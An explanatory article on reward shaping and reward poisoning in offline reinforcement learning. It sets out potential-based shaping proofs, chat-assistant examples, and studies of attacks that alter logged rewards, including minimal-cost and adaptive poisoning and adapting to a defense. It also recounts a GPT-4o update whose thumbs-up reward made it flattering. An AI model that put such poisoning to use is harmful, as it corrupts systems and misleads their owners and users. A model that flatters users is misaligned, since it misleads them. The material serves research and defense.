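# Adversarial and benign reward shaping in offline reinforcement learning

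## Learning from logged rewards, and the two uses of an added reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical scores, called rewards. In reward shaping, the designer adds an extra reward to the original one, usually to help the program learn faster. An attacker can use the same technique to teach the program a behavior its owner never wanted, by raising some rewards and lowering others. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a stored record and tries nothing out during training, so an attacker who has already altered the record does not need to do anything more once training starts.

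Researchers call such an attack "adversarial reward shaping" or "reward poisoning"; "reward shaking" is not an established term. Xiaojin Zhu used "adversarial reward shaping" as a section heading in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018). Zhang, Ma and colleagues used "reward poisoning" in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) still uses it.

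### States, actions and returns

At each step, a reinforcement learner takes an action based on its state, which is what it can observe of its situation. The environment then returns a reward, which is a single number, and the next state. The learner's policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. For a chat assistant, the state can be the conversation so far, the action the next reply, and the reward a number representing the user's reaction.

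The learner does not simply go for the largest reward at the next step. It looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), γ is 0.99 and a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the learner takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the quicker route is slightly better. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, which suits conversations because users sometimes leave.

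The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Under the best policy these values obey a recursion:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max Q*(s', a')]

The value of an action is its own reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s', averaged over the possible next states. Knowing these values is enough to find the best policy, which is to take the highest-valued action in every state. Because the values are defined recursively, changing one reward can also change the value of every earlier action that leads to it.

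Suppose an assistant receives a vague question and has two options. It can answer immediately, which ends the chat and earns a mean reward of 0.6, because six in ten users give a thumbs-up worth 1 and the rest give nothing. Or it can first ask what the user means, which earns 0 but leads to a second state where the question is clear and answering earns 1.

| State | Action | Mean reward | What follows |
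|---|---|---|---|
| Vague question | Answer now | 0.6 | The chat ends |
| Vague question | Ask first | 0 | The question is clear |
| Clear question | Answer | 1 | The chat ends |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, answering now has a return of 0.6 and asking first has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so asking first is better by 0.3. Below γ = 0.6, the later reward is discounted so much that answering now is better. A learner with γ = 0 would compare 0.6 with 0 and never ask.

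### Learning from a fixed record

Reinforcement learning is usually online, meaning that the learner repeatedly acts, observes what happens and improves its policy. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is often expensive, as with robots, and sometimes dangerous, as with self-driving cars or medical treatment. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed dataset of transitions, each containing a state, the action a person or system took there, the reward and the next state. The policy that chose those actions, called the behavior policy, might be an earlier version of the assistant, and the learner may not know what it was. The new policy interacts with real users only after training ends.

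An offline learner therefore cannot find out what would have happened if the behavior policy had acted differently. If the earlier assistant never asked a clarifying question, the log has no row for "ask first" and nothing to support the figure of 0.9. This is called a problem of coverage, meaning how well the logged data represent the situations a policy would meet and the actions it would take. Many offline methods use pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of actions that have little data.

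An offline learner also cannot check a recorded reward by trying the action again. An online learner that receives one false reward will usually collect correct ones for the same action later, and these dilute the error unless the attacker controls them too. *COPA* (2022), a paper on certifying offline learners against poisoned data, reviews earlier attacks both on stored datasets and on rewards during live interaction. To attack an offline learner, an attacker needs access only to the stored dataset, and only once, but must decide on the changes before training starts. Zhu treats poisoning as a control problem in which the attacker steers the learner, and observes that if the learner trains on a whole batch, the attacker has only one step to take, which is choosing the dataset. Zhu's example is a simple classifier, but the same reasoning applies to a file of logged rewards.

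Behavior cloning is a simple method that trains a policy to copy the logged actions and ignores the rewards, so altered rewards do not affect it. It works well when experts produced the log. If the earlier assistant was mediocre, a faithful copy will be too, whereas offline reinforcement learning can use the rewards to pick out what worked, as Murphy explains. Its advantage over copying therefore depends on the same rewards that an attacker would edit.

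### From a reaction to a number in a log

Textbooks treat the reward as given, but in a log of user feedback, someone has to define it from what users did. A thumbs-up can be recorded as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0 or −1. A video service can record either the seconds watched or the share of the video watched, and the choice matters because half of a one-minute clip is a large share but only 30 seconds. Most users give no feedback, and those cases need a reward value too.

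*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta did this. Users of the company's chatbot could leave a heart on a reply, and about one reply in a thousand received one. The team labeled each reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 otherwise, so a 0 could mean that the user disliked the reply, was indifferent to it or never noticed the option. They built a dataset of a million labeled examples, raising the share with hearts to 10%, and used it to train a reward model, a second model that estimates how likely a reply is to get a heart. They used that estimate as a reward, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in different training runs, alongside a helpfulness reward with a fixed weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a fixed weight of 0.3.

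The chatbot wrote new replies during training and the reward model scored them, so the learning was not strictly offline. But all the evidence about hearts came from the log, so a false heart there could affect the scores of replies that no user had seen.

Getting from logs to a reward takes more steps in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system built for Meta's social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The platform logs millions of conversations, filters them for privacy and safety, and removes near-duplicates. It also adjusts the mixture so that, for example, no character supplies more than 3% of the conversations and at least 10% of the samples come from a first turn. Annotators compare alternative replies and mark which is more engaging, and a preference model trained on their choices supplies the main reward. Other models predict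 user behavior, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes. The team relied less on these because it found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering.

Several parties can therefore change the number before a learner sees it:

- Users decide whether to react at all, and nothing obliges them to react sincerely. Han and colleagues call such feedback "occasionally adversarial". They did little to filter it and left adversarial examples in the data for the heart model, counting on the separate safety reward to hold the model in check.
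- The platform decides which conversations survive and how often each kind appears. Raising hearts from a tenth of a percent to 10% of the examples is an ordinary step against scarcity, but it also gives each heart far more influence, false ones included.
- Data suppliers employ people whose judgments become rewards. In the Meta pipeline for chat characters an annotator's choice feeds the primary reward, so a dishonest supplier might do more damage than a dishonest user.
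- The designer decides what counts as a 1, what weight each signal gets and whether to add further terms.

Unless the log also records where each number came from, a 1 from a satisfied user is identical to a 1 from a prankster.

Accurately logged rewards can still mislead a learner. Nie and colleagues at Meta noticed that users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying reply and save it for the concrete answer at the end, so their model of thumbs-up reactions favored wordy answers over clarifying questions. Similarly, in the illustration, "ask first" earns 0 although it is the better action. The 0 accurately records what users did, and it misleads only a learner that judges the clarifying reply by its own reward and gives it no credit for the answer that follows. The Meta team trained on single replies, with the earlier conversation held fixed. Because the thumbs-up model was biased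 toward wordy answers and had other biases, they did not use it as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They used it to help rank candidate replies, and the chat model then learned to imitate the best ones.

Behavior cloning only copies logged actions, so altered rewards do not affect it unless someone uses rewards to choose which actions it copies.

### The same sum for designer and attacker

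Designers have an old and respectable reason to add rewards. Wiewiora (2017), in the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping*, traces the inspiration to animal training, in which the trainer rewards steps toward a trick long before the animal can do the whole of it. In chess the natural reward is a win or a loss, and it comes once, at the end of the game. A learner that starts from random moves gets very little guidance from that, so the designer adds smaller rewards for progress. In symbols, the learner trains on

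r' = r + F

where r is the original reward and F is the added term, which may depend on the state, the action and the next state. F can be negative, in which case it works as a penalty.

The added reward can come from user feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, had introduced "an additional reward signal" based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI expected the signal to be useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the updated model was noticeably more flattering and agreeable, so OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company thought the new signal had probably contributed to the change.

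Research on reward attacks uses the same formula with different letters. In Zhu's account, the adversary intercepts the reward r on its way to the learner and passes on r + u. Zhang and colleagues write r + δ. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the victim is an offline learner, and the attacker replaces the whole reward function with the closest one that makes a chosen target policy the single best. The difference between the new rewards and the original ones is again an F. In all these cases, the learner sees only the sum and cannot compare it with the original reward.

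In the illustration, suppose someone adds 0.4 to the reward for "answer now". The return for answering rises to 1.0, above the 0.9 for asking, and the learner stops asking. The person adding the 0.4 might be a designer who finds clarifying questions tiresome or a competitor who wants the assistant to guess and get things wrong, but the learner ends up with the same policy either way.

The sum alone does not separate harmless from hostile shaping, and there are three views of what does. On the view from form, the difference lies in F itself. Potential-based shaping, F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where Φ gives each state a number, leaves the best policy unchanged, whoever adds it. On the view from goal, shaping is hostile when the person who controls F wants the learner to acquire a worse policy, or one that serves that person instead of the learner's owner. On the view from effect, the test is how well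 the learned policy does on the original reward, regardless of formula or motive. The impatient designer passes the test of goal but fails the test of effect, because the assistant now earns 0.6 on the original reward when it could have earned 0.9.

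## The designer's view: shaping that cannot change the best policy

A learner that is rewarded only at the end of a long task, such as a chess game, has to work out which of its earlier actions led to the reward. This is hard because the number of situations that can follow an action grows exponentially with the delay. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, measured this difficulty by the "reward horizon", the number of decisions a learner makes before it gets accurate feedback. They built a simple learning algorithm and proved that the experience it needs grows exponentially with the reward horizon but does not depend on the total number of states. They argue that a well-chosen added reward shortens this horizon. In a maze where every step in the right direction earns a reward, the learner can judge each step almost immediately and doesn't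 have to find the exit by chance before it learns anything.

The learner tries to maximize its total reward, including the shaping rewards the designer adds as hints. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding toward the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. The program rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, and collected the bonus on the part of each circle that led toward the goal. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a similar failure with a soccer robot, which was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

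In slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the bicycle problem to a short row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the last step, into the goal, which gives 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back gives a total of 1. Without discounting, the rider can repeat this forever and collect more than it could by reaching the goal. The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 for every step back. Going forward and back then totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

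### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this kind of repair always works if the designer adds a potential-based term

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s'. Any policy that is best under the new rewards is then also best under the original ones, and the reverse holds too. Φ, the potential, can be any bounded function of the state, including a badly chosen one. According to the course notes titled *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.

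The proof consists of writing out the return under the new rewards:

G' = [r₀ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[r₂ + γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁). The second contains −Φ(s₁), which the γ in front turns into −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The potentials of s₂, s₃ and all later states cancel in the same way, like the sections of a telescope sliding into each other. After N steps, only the two ends remain:

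G' = G − Φ(s₀) + γᴺΦ(s_N)

If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the last term goes to 0. If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of the terminal state to 0. In both cases G' = G − Φ(s₀). The learner is in s₀ before it chooses anything, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

The same argument works from any later state, so Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) for every action. Subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state cannot change which action is best. As Klassen notes, this equation holds for every policy, not only the best one, so a policy that falls 0.05 short of the best under the shaped rewards also falls 0.05 short under the original ones. This matters in practice because learners rarely reach the exact optimum.

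Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that without further knowledge of how the environment responds to actions, no other added term is safe in every case. A designer who knows the task can sometimes use other terms safely. In the example of the vague question, adding 0.2 to "answer now" raises its return from 0.6 to 0.8, still below the 0.9 for asking. But the designer has to know both returns to be sure of this, and a designer who knows them has little need for the added term.

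These results are a strong reason to define benign shaping by its form. The guarantee covers every Φ, so it does not depend on the designer's skill or honesty. A competitor who could add only potential-based terms might slow the assistant's learning but could not turn guessing into the best policy. We can know this without establishing the competitor's motives or waiting to see what the assistant learns. The converse shows that any looser definition would admit terms that change the best policy in some environment.

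The size of the hint does not change the best policy either, because doubling Φ gives another potential. An ordinary bonus needs careful tuning, since a small one may do nothing and a large one may produce circling. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, on a humanoid robot, potential-based terms made learning only marginally faster than ordinary bonuses but were much more robust to scaling, and so easier to tune.

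The guarantee depends on the details of the shaping, especially how the designer handles the end of an episode. Forbes and colleagues explain that if the final state has a nonzero potential, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where and when the episode ends, which the learner can influence. They credit Grześ (2017) with the solution, which is to set the final potential to 0. Suppose a designer considers it a good sign when a chat ends after one reply and gives that ending a potential of 0.5. "Answer now" then gains 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which no later step cancels, and its return rises to 1.05, above the 0.9 for asking. Giving all endings the same positive potential can also change the best policy when γ is below 1, because the leftover term is larger for shorter chats.

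This mistake is easy to make with logged data. Some users clarify their question and then leave, so the last recorded state is "clear question". A script that uses that state's potential instead of the correct value, 0, credits the assistant with a gain that no later row cancels.

Forbes and colleagues describe a 2015 method by Harutyunyan and colleagues that turns ordinary bonuses into potential-based ones, using potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that the method preserves the best choice only for the first action of a sequence, and that later actions can be worse under the original reward.

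### Shaping the choice between answering and asking

Suppose the designer wants to encourage clarifying questions and sets Φ = 0.5 for the state "clear question" and 0 everywhere else. The discount factor is still 0.9.

| State | Action | Original reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague question | Answer now | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Vague question | Ask first | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
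| Clear question | Answer | 1 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |

With the potential added, asking earns an immediate 0.45, and the assistant loses 0.5 when it answers the clarified question. Discounted by one step, that loss is also 0.45. The potential only moves part of the reward to an earlier step, so the return for asking is still 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the return for answering immediately is still 0.6.

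The loss of 0.5 keeps the hint from changing the best policy. Suppose the assistant can keep asking after the question is clear, the user never leaves, and the designer simply adds a reward of 0.45 for each question. Asking forever then has a return of 0.45 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.5, compared with 1.35 for asking once and answering, so the assistant behaves like the bicycle and never answers. With the potential-based term, each extra question in the clear state instead gets a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05. Over an endless chat, these discounted losses cancel the 0.45 from the first question, so asking forever has a return of 0, as it did without shaping.

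Suppose the designer also sets Φ = 0.2 for the starting state. Both actions there lose 0.2, which is the −Φ(s₀) term from the proof. The return falls to 0.4 for answering and 0.7 for asking, so the gap between them is still 0.3.

Ng and colleagues suggested using the value of each state under the best policy as its potential. In the example, these values are 0.9 for the vague question and 1 for the clear one. The shaped reward is then 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 for answering immediately and 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 for asking. The best action now has the highest immediate reward, so even a learner that considers only the next step would choose correctly. In Laud and DeJong's terms, the reward horizon has shrunk to one decision. However, the designer must already have solved the task to compute this potential.

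### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained simply how a potential affects a learner. The proof concerns Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values. After each experience, Q-learning computes a target, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and moves one entry part of the way toward it. The error is the difference between the target and the entry before the update.

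Wiewiora compared two such learners. One starts from some table Q and receives shaped rewards. The other receives only the original rewards, but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Their errors are:

- with shaping: r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)
- with a different start: r + γ max [Q(s', a') + Φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The two learners' errors contain the same terms in a different order. If both learners have the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount. In the example, with Q at 0 throughout, the first experience of asking gives the shaped learner an error of 0.45 from the added reward. The other learner receives no added reward, but its table already lists the clear state at 0.5, so its error is also 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

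The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most learners choose actions by comparing values within a state, so they behave identically with either table. This includes learners that always take the highest-valued action and those that sometimes try another at random.

A potential therefore works like a first guess about how good each state is, which experience then corrects, so a bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora points out that a learner whose initial values are too low may need time exponential in the size of the task to find a goal. In a deterministic environment, starting with values that are too high avoids this.

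### Computing the potential automatically

Computing the best potential requires already having solved the task, so researchers have looked for approximations. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the learner's current value estimate, multiplied by a weight, and updates the potential as the estimate improves. This made online training faster in tests on 40 Atari games. Because the potential keeps changing during training, the paper separately proves that learning converges. The proof covers weights below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is never more than 1. The weight that worked best across the games was about 2, so the evidence that the method is harmless in those experiments is empirical.

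Potentials can also be computed from an existing log. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) studies logs with confounding, which means that whoever produced the log could see something it does not record. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a hallway in small or big steps and can be stable or unstable. The demonstrators can sense which step size will restore their balance. A competent demonstrator chooses that size and an incompetent one chooses the other, but the log shows only the steps and their results. The table gives the potentials computed from different sources for the start of the hallway, and the reward each would add when the robot becomes stable.

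| Source of the potential | Unstable | Stable | Added reward for becoming stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| True best values | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Standard estimate, competent demonstrator | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Standard estimate, incompetent demonstrator | −23 | −42 | −19 |
| Upper bound by Li and colleagues | 9.0 | 9.5 | +0.5 |

More data would not correct the standard estimates, because no row contains the missing information. Li and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on the true value. For each action in a state, they use the recorded results for the share of cases in which the demonstrator took it, and assume the best possible reward and next state for the rest. If there are several logs, they take the lowest bound for each state. The bounds in the robot example are too high, but the difference between them is right, and the added reward depends on that difference.

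They then tested the potentials on learners that trained online in small grid worlds, where wind that the learners could not observe could push them off course. In an open grid, potentials from the new bound did no better than those from standard estimates. In three grids with lava, potentials from standard estimates hindered learning, because one demonstrator had taken a risky route only when there was no wind, and this was missing from the log. With potentials from the new bound, the learner reached the best policy efficiently.

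Every potential in the table, even the one that penalizes becoming stable by 19, leaves the best policy unchanged. In their impact statement, Li and colleagues give this as a major reason for not highlighting any societal consequences. By the same reasoning, an attacker who altered a log used only to compute a potential could slow learning but could not change which policy is best. This argument assumes that the learner goes on to practice with true rewards, as Li and colleagues' learners did. An offline learner gets no such practice, so it cannot correct a bad first guess.

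### When the log has no record of an action

Wiewiora's proof requires two learners to have the same experiences, which they do if both train on the same fixed log. For a tabular offline Q-learner, adding a potential-based term to the reward is therefore equivalent to changing the initial Q-values. Training can revise Q-values only for state-action pairs that appear in the log, so the others keep their initial values.

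If the table starts at 0 and the learner again uses the log with no row for "ask first", then without shaping the value of answering rises to 0.6, the value of asking stays at 0, and the learner answers. With a potential of 0.7 for the vague question, the value of answering settles at 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. The value of asking is still 0 because no row updates it, so the learner asks. The theorem still holds, because shaping lowers the true returns of both actions by 0.7 and asking remains better by the same amount. But the learner compares a shaped value for answering with an unshaped initial value for asking. Asking happens to be the better action here. If it drove users away, the arithmetic would be the same and the learner would still ask.

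A neural network has no separate entry for each action, so its value for an unlogged action depends on how the network was initialized and what it learned from similar logged actions. *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses this by adding the same constant b to every reward. In an endless task, this raises the correct value of every action by b/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 an extra reward of 1 raises all values by 100. A network usually starts with values near 0. Training raises the values of logged actions, but those of unlogged actions tend to lag behind, so the learner becomes more likely to choose logged actions. This is a form of pessimism, which offline learners need.

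Sun and colleagues tried positive and negative shifts with two established offline methods: BCQ, which keeps the learner's choices close to the logged actions, and CQL, which lowers the estimated values of unlogged ones. They ran each experiment ten times on simulated robot tasks. A positive shift improved performance in every case, and a negative shift made it worse. They acknowledge having no theory for choosing the size of the shift.

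In an endless task, adding a constant b to every reward is potential-based shaping, with Φ = −b/(1 − γ) in every state. The best policy stays the same in theory, so all of the benefit comes from how an imperfect learner reaches it. In a task that ends, the final potential has to be 0, so the constant shift is no longer potential-based and can change the best policy. Suppose a platform that used to record approval as 1 and everything else as 0 now records them as 0 and −1, which subtracts 1 from every reward. In the example, answering now has a return of −0.4 and asking first has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, so the assistant does better by guessing and ending the chat. A positive shift biases the assistant toward longer chats.

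Zhang and Tan (2023), in *Adaptive Reward Shifting Based on Behavior Proximity for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave up invariance on purpose. Their method first trains a model of the behavior policy. In each state it then measures how far the new policy has moved from that model, and sets the size of the shift accordingly. It adds the shift to the rewards of logged actions and subtracts it from the estimated values of actions outside the log. As the new policy comes closer to the old one, the shift shrinks and the learner gets more room to improve. (Zhang and Tan abbreviate their method "PBRS", which elsewhere usually stands for potential-based reward shaping.)

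Zhang and Tan tested the new method on 12 datasets from simulated robots, scored so that 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert one. Its scores totaled 1,076.3, against 1,027.1 for CQL, and it did better on 11 of the 12 datasets. They used four random seeds and tuned the method's overall strength separately for each task, which may inflate the result somewhat.

They also showed that CQL amounts to a version of their method with the same fixed shift everywhere, and proved that a large fixed shift can make the learner less likely to choose the best action when that action is missing from the log. Their adaptive shift reduces this risk but does not remove it. The adaptive shift can treat two actions in the same state differently even if both lead to the same next state, which a difference of potentials between states cannot do. Defining benign shaping only by that form would exclude a method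 designed to keep offline learners from trusting values they cannot check. It would also accept the potential of 0.7 that led a learner to an action missing from the log.

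## The attacker's view: the same channel with another goal

Defining benign shaping by its form leaves out the aim of the person who adds the reward. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) focus on that aim in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*. They attack an offline learner by editing its logged rewards, and they distinguish this from reward shaping by its goal. Shaping is meant to help the learner quickly reach the policy that was already best, while the attacker wants it to learn a different policy with the smallest possible change to the rewards.

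Knowing the person's aim also helps to predict what they will do next. The bonus of 0.4 for "answer now" could come from an impatient designer or from a competitor. The designer will probably remove it if the owner shows that users are getting wrong answers. If the owner starts checking the rewards for "answer now", the competitor can get the same policy by lowering the rewards for "ask first" instead. An owner who mistakes the competitor for a careless colleague will correct one entry, and the competitor will regain control of the assistant by changing another. The owner cannot tell the two apart from the formula for F or the policy learned so far.

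### Steering a learner at the lowest cost

Zhu treats the attacker's aim as a problem in control theory, which studies how to steer a system when the inputs carry a penalty. The system here is the learner, a multi-armed bandit that repeatedly chooses among a few options, called arms, and gets a reward for each choice. Its choices do not change its situation, so there is only one state.

At any round, the learner's condition consists of how often it has tried each arm, the average reward it has recorded for each, and the arm it has just chosen. The adversary's control input is u, the number added to the current reward. The learner updates its averages with the altered reward and uses them to choose the next arm. In Zhu's example, each round has a running cost for the adversary:

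g = u² + λ · (1 if the learner did not choose the target arm, otherwise 0)

The first term measures the effort of changing the reward, and the second is a penalty for failure. The adversary looks for the inputs that minimize their sum. λ weights the penalty relative to the effort. With λ = 0.1, missing the target once adds as much to the sum as changing a reward by about 0.32, so an adversary with a small λ would often rather stay hidden than win every round. Because u is squared, the effort term is also smaller when a change is spread over many rewards. Ten changes of 0.1 add 0.1 in total, while a single change of 1 adds 1.

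Zhu points out that the target arm need not be the worst one. A seller may want a shop's recommender to favor a certain kettle, whether or not it is the worst. If that kettle is almost as good as the best, the attack can succeed completely while harming the shop's customers very little. This is still an attack if attacks are defined by their goal, but a test based only on damage would barely detect it.

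The formulation is incomplete where the argument from aims is strongest. As Zhu acknowledges, it mostly treats the learner as a machine with a fixed rule, whereas a real owner may notice the attack and respond. It also assumes that the adversary knows the rule, but real learning systems are complex and often partly hidden.

### Teachers with the same mathematics

Zhang and colleagues formulate a similar problem for a learner that keeps a table of action values. Their attacker minimizes the expected number of rounds in which the table does not match a target policy. They note that a teacher can use the same framework to help a learner find the best policy as quickly as possible. The teacher only has to set the best policy as the target.

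The benign version of the problem is older than the adversarial one. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) considers teachers who want students to study, parents who want a child to come home after school, and firms that want customers to buy. (This is Haoqi Zhang, not Xuezhou Zhang, who led the work on reward poisoning.) The interested party adds incentives to the agent's own rewards, so the agent plans with R' = R + Δ. The interested party has a spending limit and cannot use punishments, but it can require a small margin so that the agent prefers the desired behavior rather than being indifferent. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) studies how to induce one policy chosen in advance, and shows that this is a linear program if the interested party knows the agent's rewards.

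If an attack budget replaces the spending limit, this is close to reward poisoning, with one difference that does not appear in the equation. The child who comes home actually gets the snack money, so R' measures what coming home is worth to the child. A learner trained on a poisoned log gets only false reward values, and its owner bears the resulting loss, measured by the original reward.

Research on attacks and research on benign reward shaping also share vocabulary. In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) describe an attacker who "teaches" a target policy by altering rewards and the effects of actions. They conclude that this is easy under mild conditions, whether the agent plans offline in the altered environment or learns online. The thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses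 almost the same setup for a benign purpose, with a teacher who replaces the original rewards so that the learner reaches a target policy sooner.

*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to expressing the difference in aims as a formula. The designer wants to keep an agent from taking certain forbidden actions. Both the designer's objective and an attacker's penalize the distance between the new rewards and the original ones. This penalty can represent the incentives a designer has to pay or an attacker's need for stealth. But the designer's objective also includes a term for good performance on the original task, weighted by λ, which the attacker's lacks.

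The designer's problem is harder than forcing a single target policy, which is tractable. Banihashem and colleagues proved that finding even an approximately optimal way to rule out the forbidden actions is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. The difficulty comes from the number of acceptable policies, which can grow exponentially. The problem is still hard when λ is 0 and the designer is indifferent to the original task, so an attacker who only wanted to rule out some actions would face the same difficulty.

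### What changes when the goal is hostile

Zhang and colleagues allow an attacker to choose a target policy for only a few states and leave the learner free everywhere else. For example, a competitor might care only about questions that mention one product, and the assistant's average score could then look normal. The attacker in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) has no target policy and tries to make the learner's return as low as possible.

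Hostile changes also do not average out the way accidental errors do. Suppose a log has 1,000 records of "answer now", and a fault moves each reward up or down by 0.4 at random. The average typically shifts by only about 0.013, because the errors mostly cancel. An attacker can instead raise every reward by 0.4, which shifts the average by the full 0.4 and changes the best policy. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) reports tests on a simulated walking robot. The return of the offline learner CQL fell from 3,718 to 3,152 with random noise in the records, and to 681 with deliberately chosen changes. The chosen changes were not limited to rewards.

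To choose changes well, the attacker has to know how the learner will react to them. The attacker studied by Ma and colleagues has the entire log and knows exactly how the learner uses it. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes less. Its attacker supplies or processes data, can alter only part of the dataset and needs no expertise in robotics or driving. This attacker can, however, train an agent beforehand to estimate what the victim will learn. Anyone who downloads a public dataset can also train such an agent, so assuming a well-informed attacker is less extreme in offline learning than it first seems.

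The same attacker alters only a small share of the records, and each only slightly, to avoid detection. Designers have no reason to hide their added rewards and can document them openly, though they may keep them small to avoid side effects.

An attacker can adapt to a defense. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* protects a learner by assuming that the attacker made the smallest reward change that works, and an attacker who knew this could deliberately make a slightly larger one.

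### Attacks during learning and attacks on a log

Online attackers can adapt to the learner while it trains. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five positions and a goal at the right end. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and every move subtracts 0.1, so the best policy is to always move right. The attacker wants the learner to keep walking into the wall whenever it is at the left end.

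A non-adaptive attack fixes in advance how it will change the reward for each action in each state. With changes of up to 0.2, such an attack left the learner without the target policy for an average of about 9,430 of 100,000 rounds. An adaptive attack also takes account of the learner's current table of values, and with changes of up to 1, the average was about 30 rounds. These results used different limits, but the adaptive attacks also did far better in a second experiment, where every attack could change rewards by up to 2. As the row got longer, the number of rounds without the target policy grew exponentially under the non-adaptive attack and only linearly under the adaptive ones. The advantage depends on a large enough limit, and with changes of at most 0.1 the adaptive attacks did no better.

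The non-adaptive attack is slow because the attacker has to wait for the learner to reach the states that matter by chance. An adaptive attacker first rewards the learner for going to those states, then changes what the learner does there. An attacker with access to a stored log doesn't have to wait, because every visit the learner will use is already in the file and the attacker can change them all at once. Zhang and colleagues call the attack on a log "relatively easier" for this reason.

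Ma and colleagues analyzed that easier case. Their victim first averages the logged rewards for each action in each state and counts how often the action led to each next state. It then computes the best policy for the estimated environment. The attacker can change any logged reward but not the states or actions. Their smallest experiment compares an attack with a potential-based shaping term. It has two states, A and B. Staying earns 1, moving to the other state earns 0, and γ is 0.9. The log has one record of each action.

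| Record | Clean reward | Poisoned reward | Reward after potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Best action | Stay | Move | Stay |

On the clean data, staying forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and moving once and then staying is worth 9. The attack reverses these values. To shape the rewards, Ma and colleagues set each state's potential to its best value, 10, which adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 to every reward. Both methods therefore change all four rewards by 1. The learner trained on the shaped log finds the original policy after one round of calculation, while the one trained on the poisoned log learns to move.

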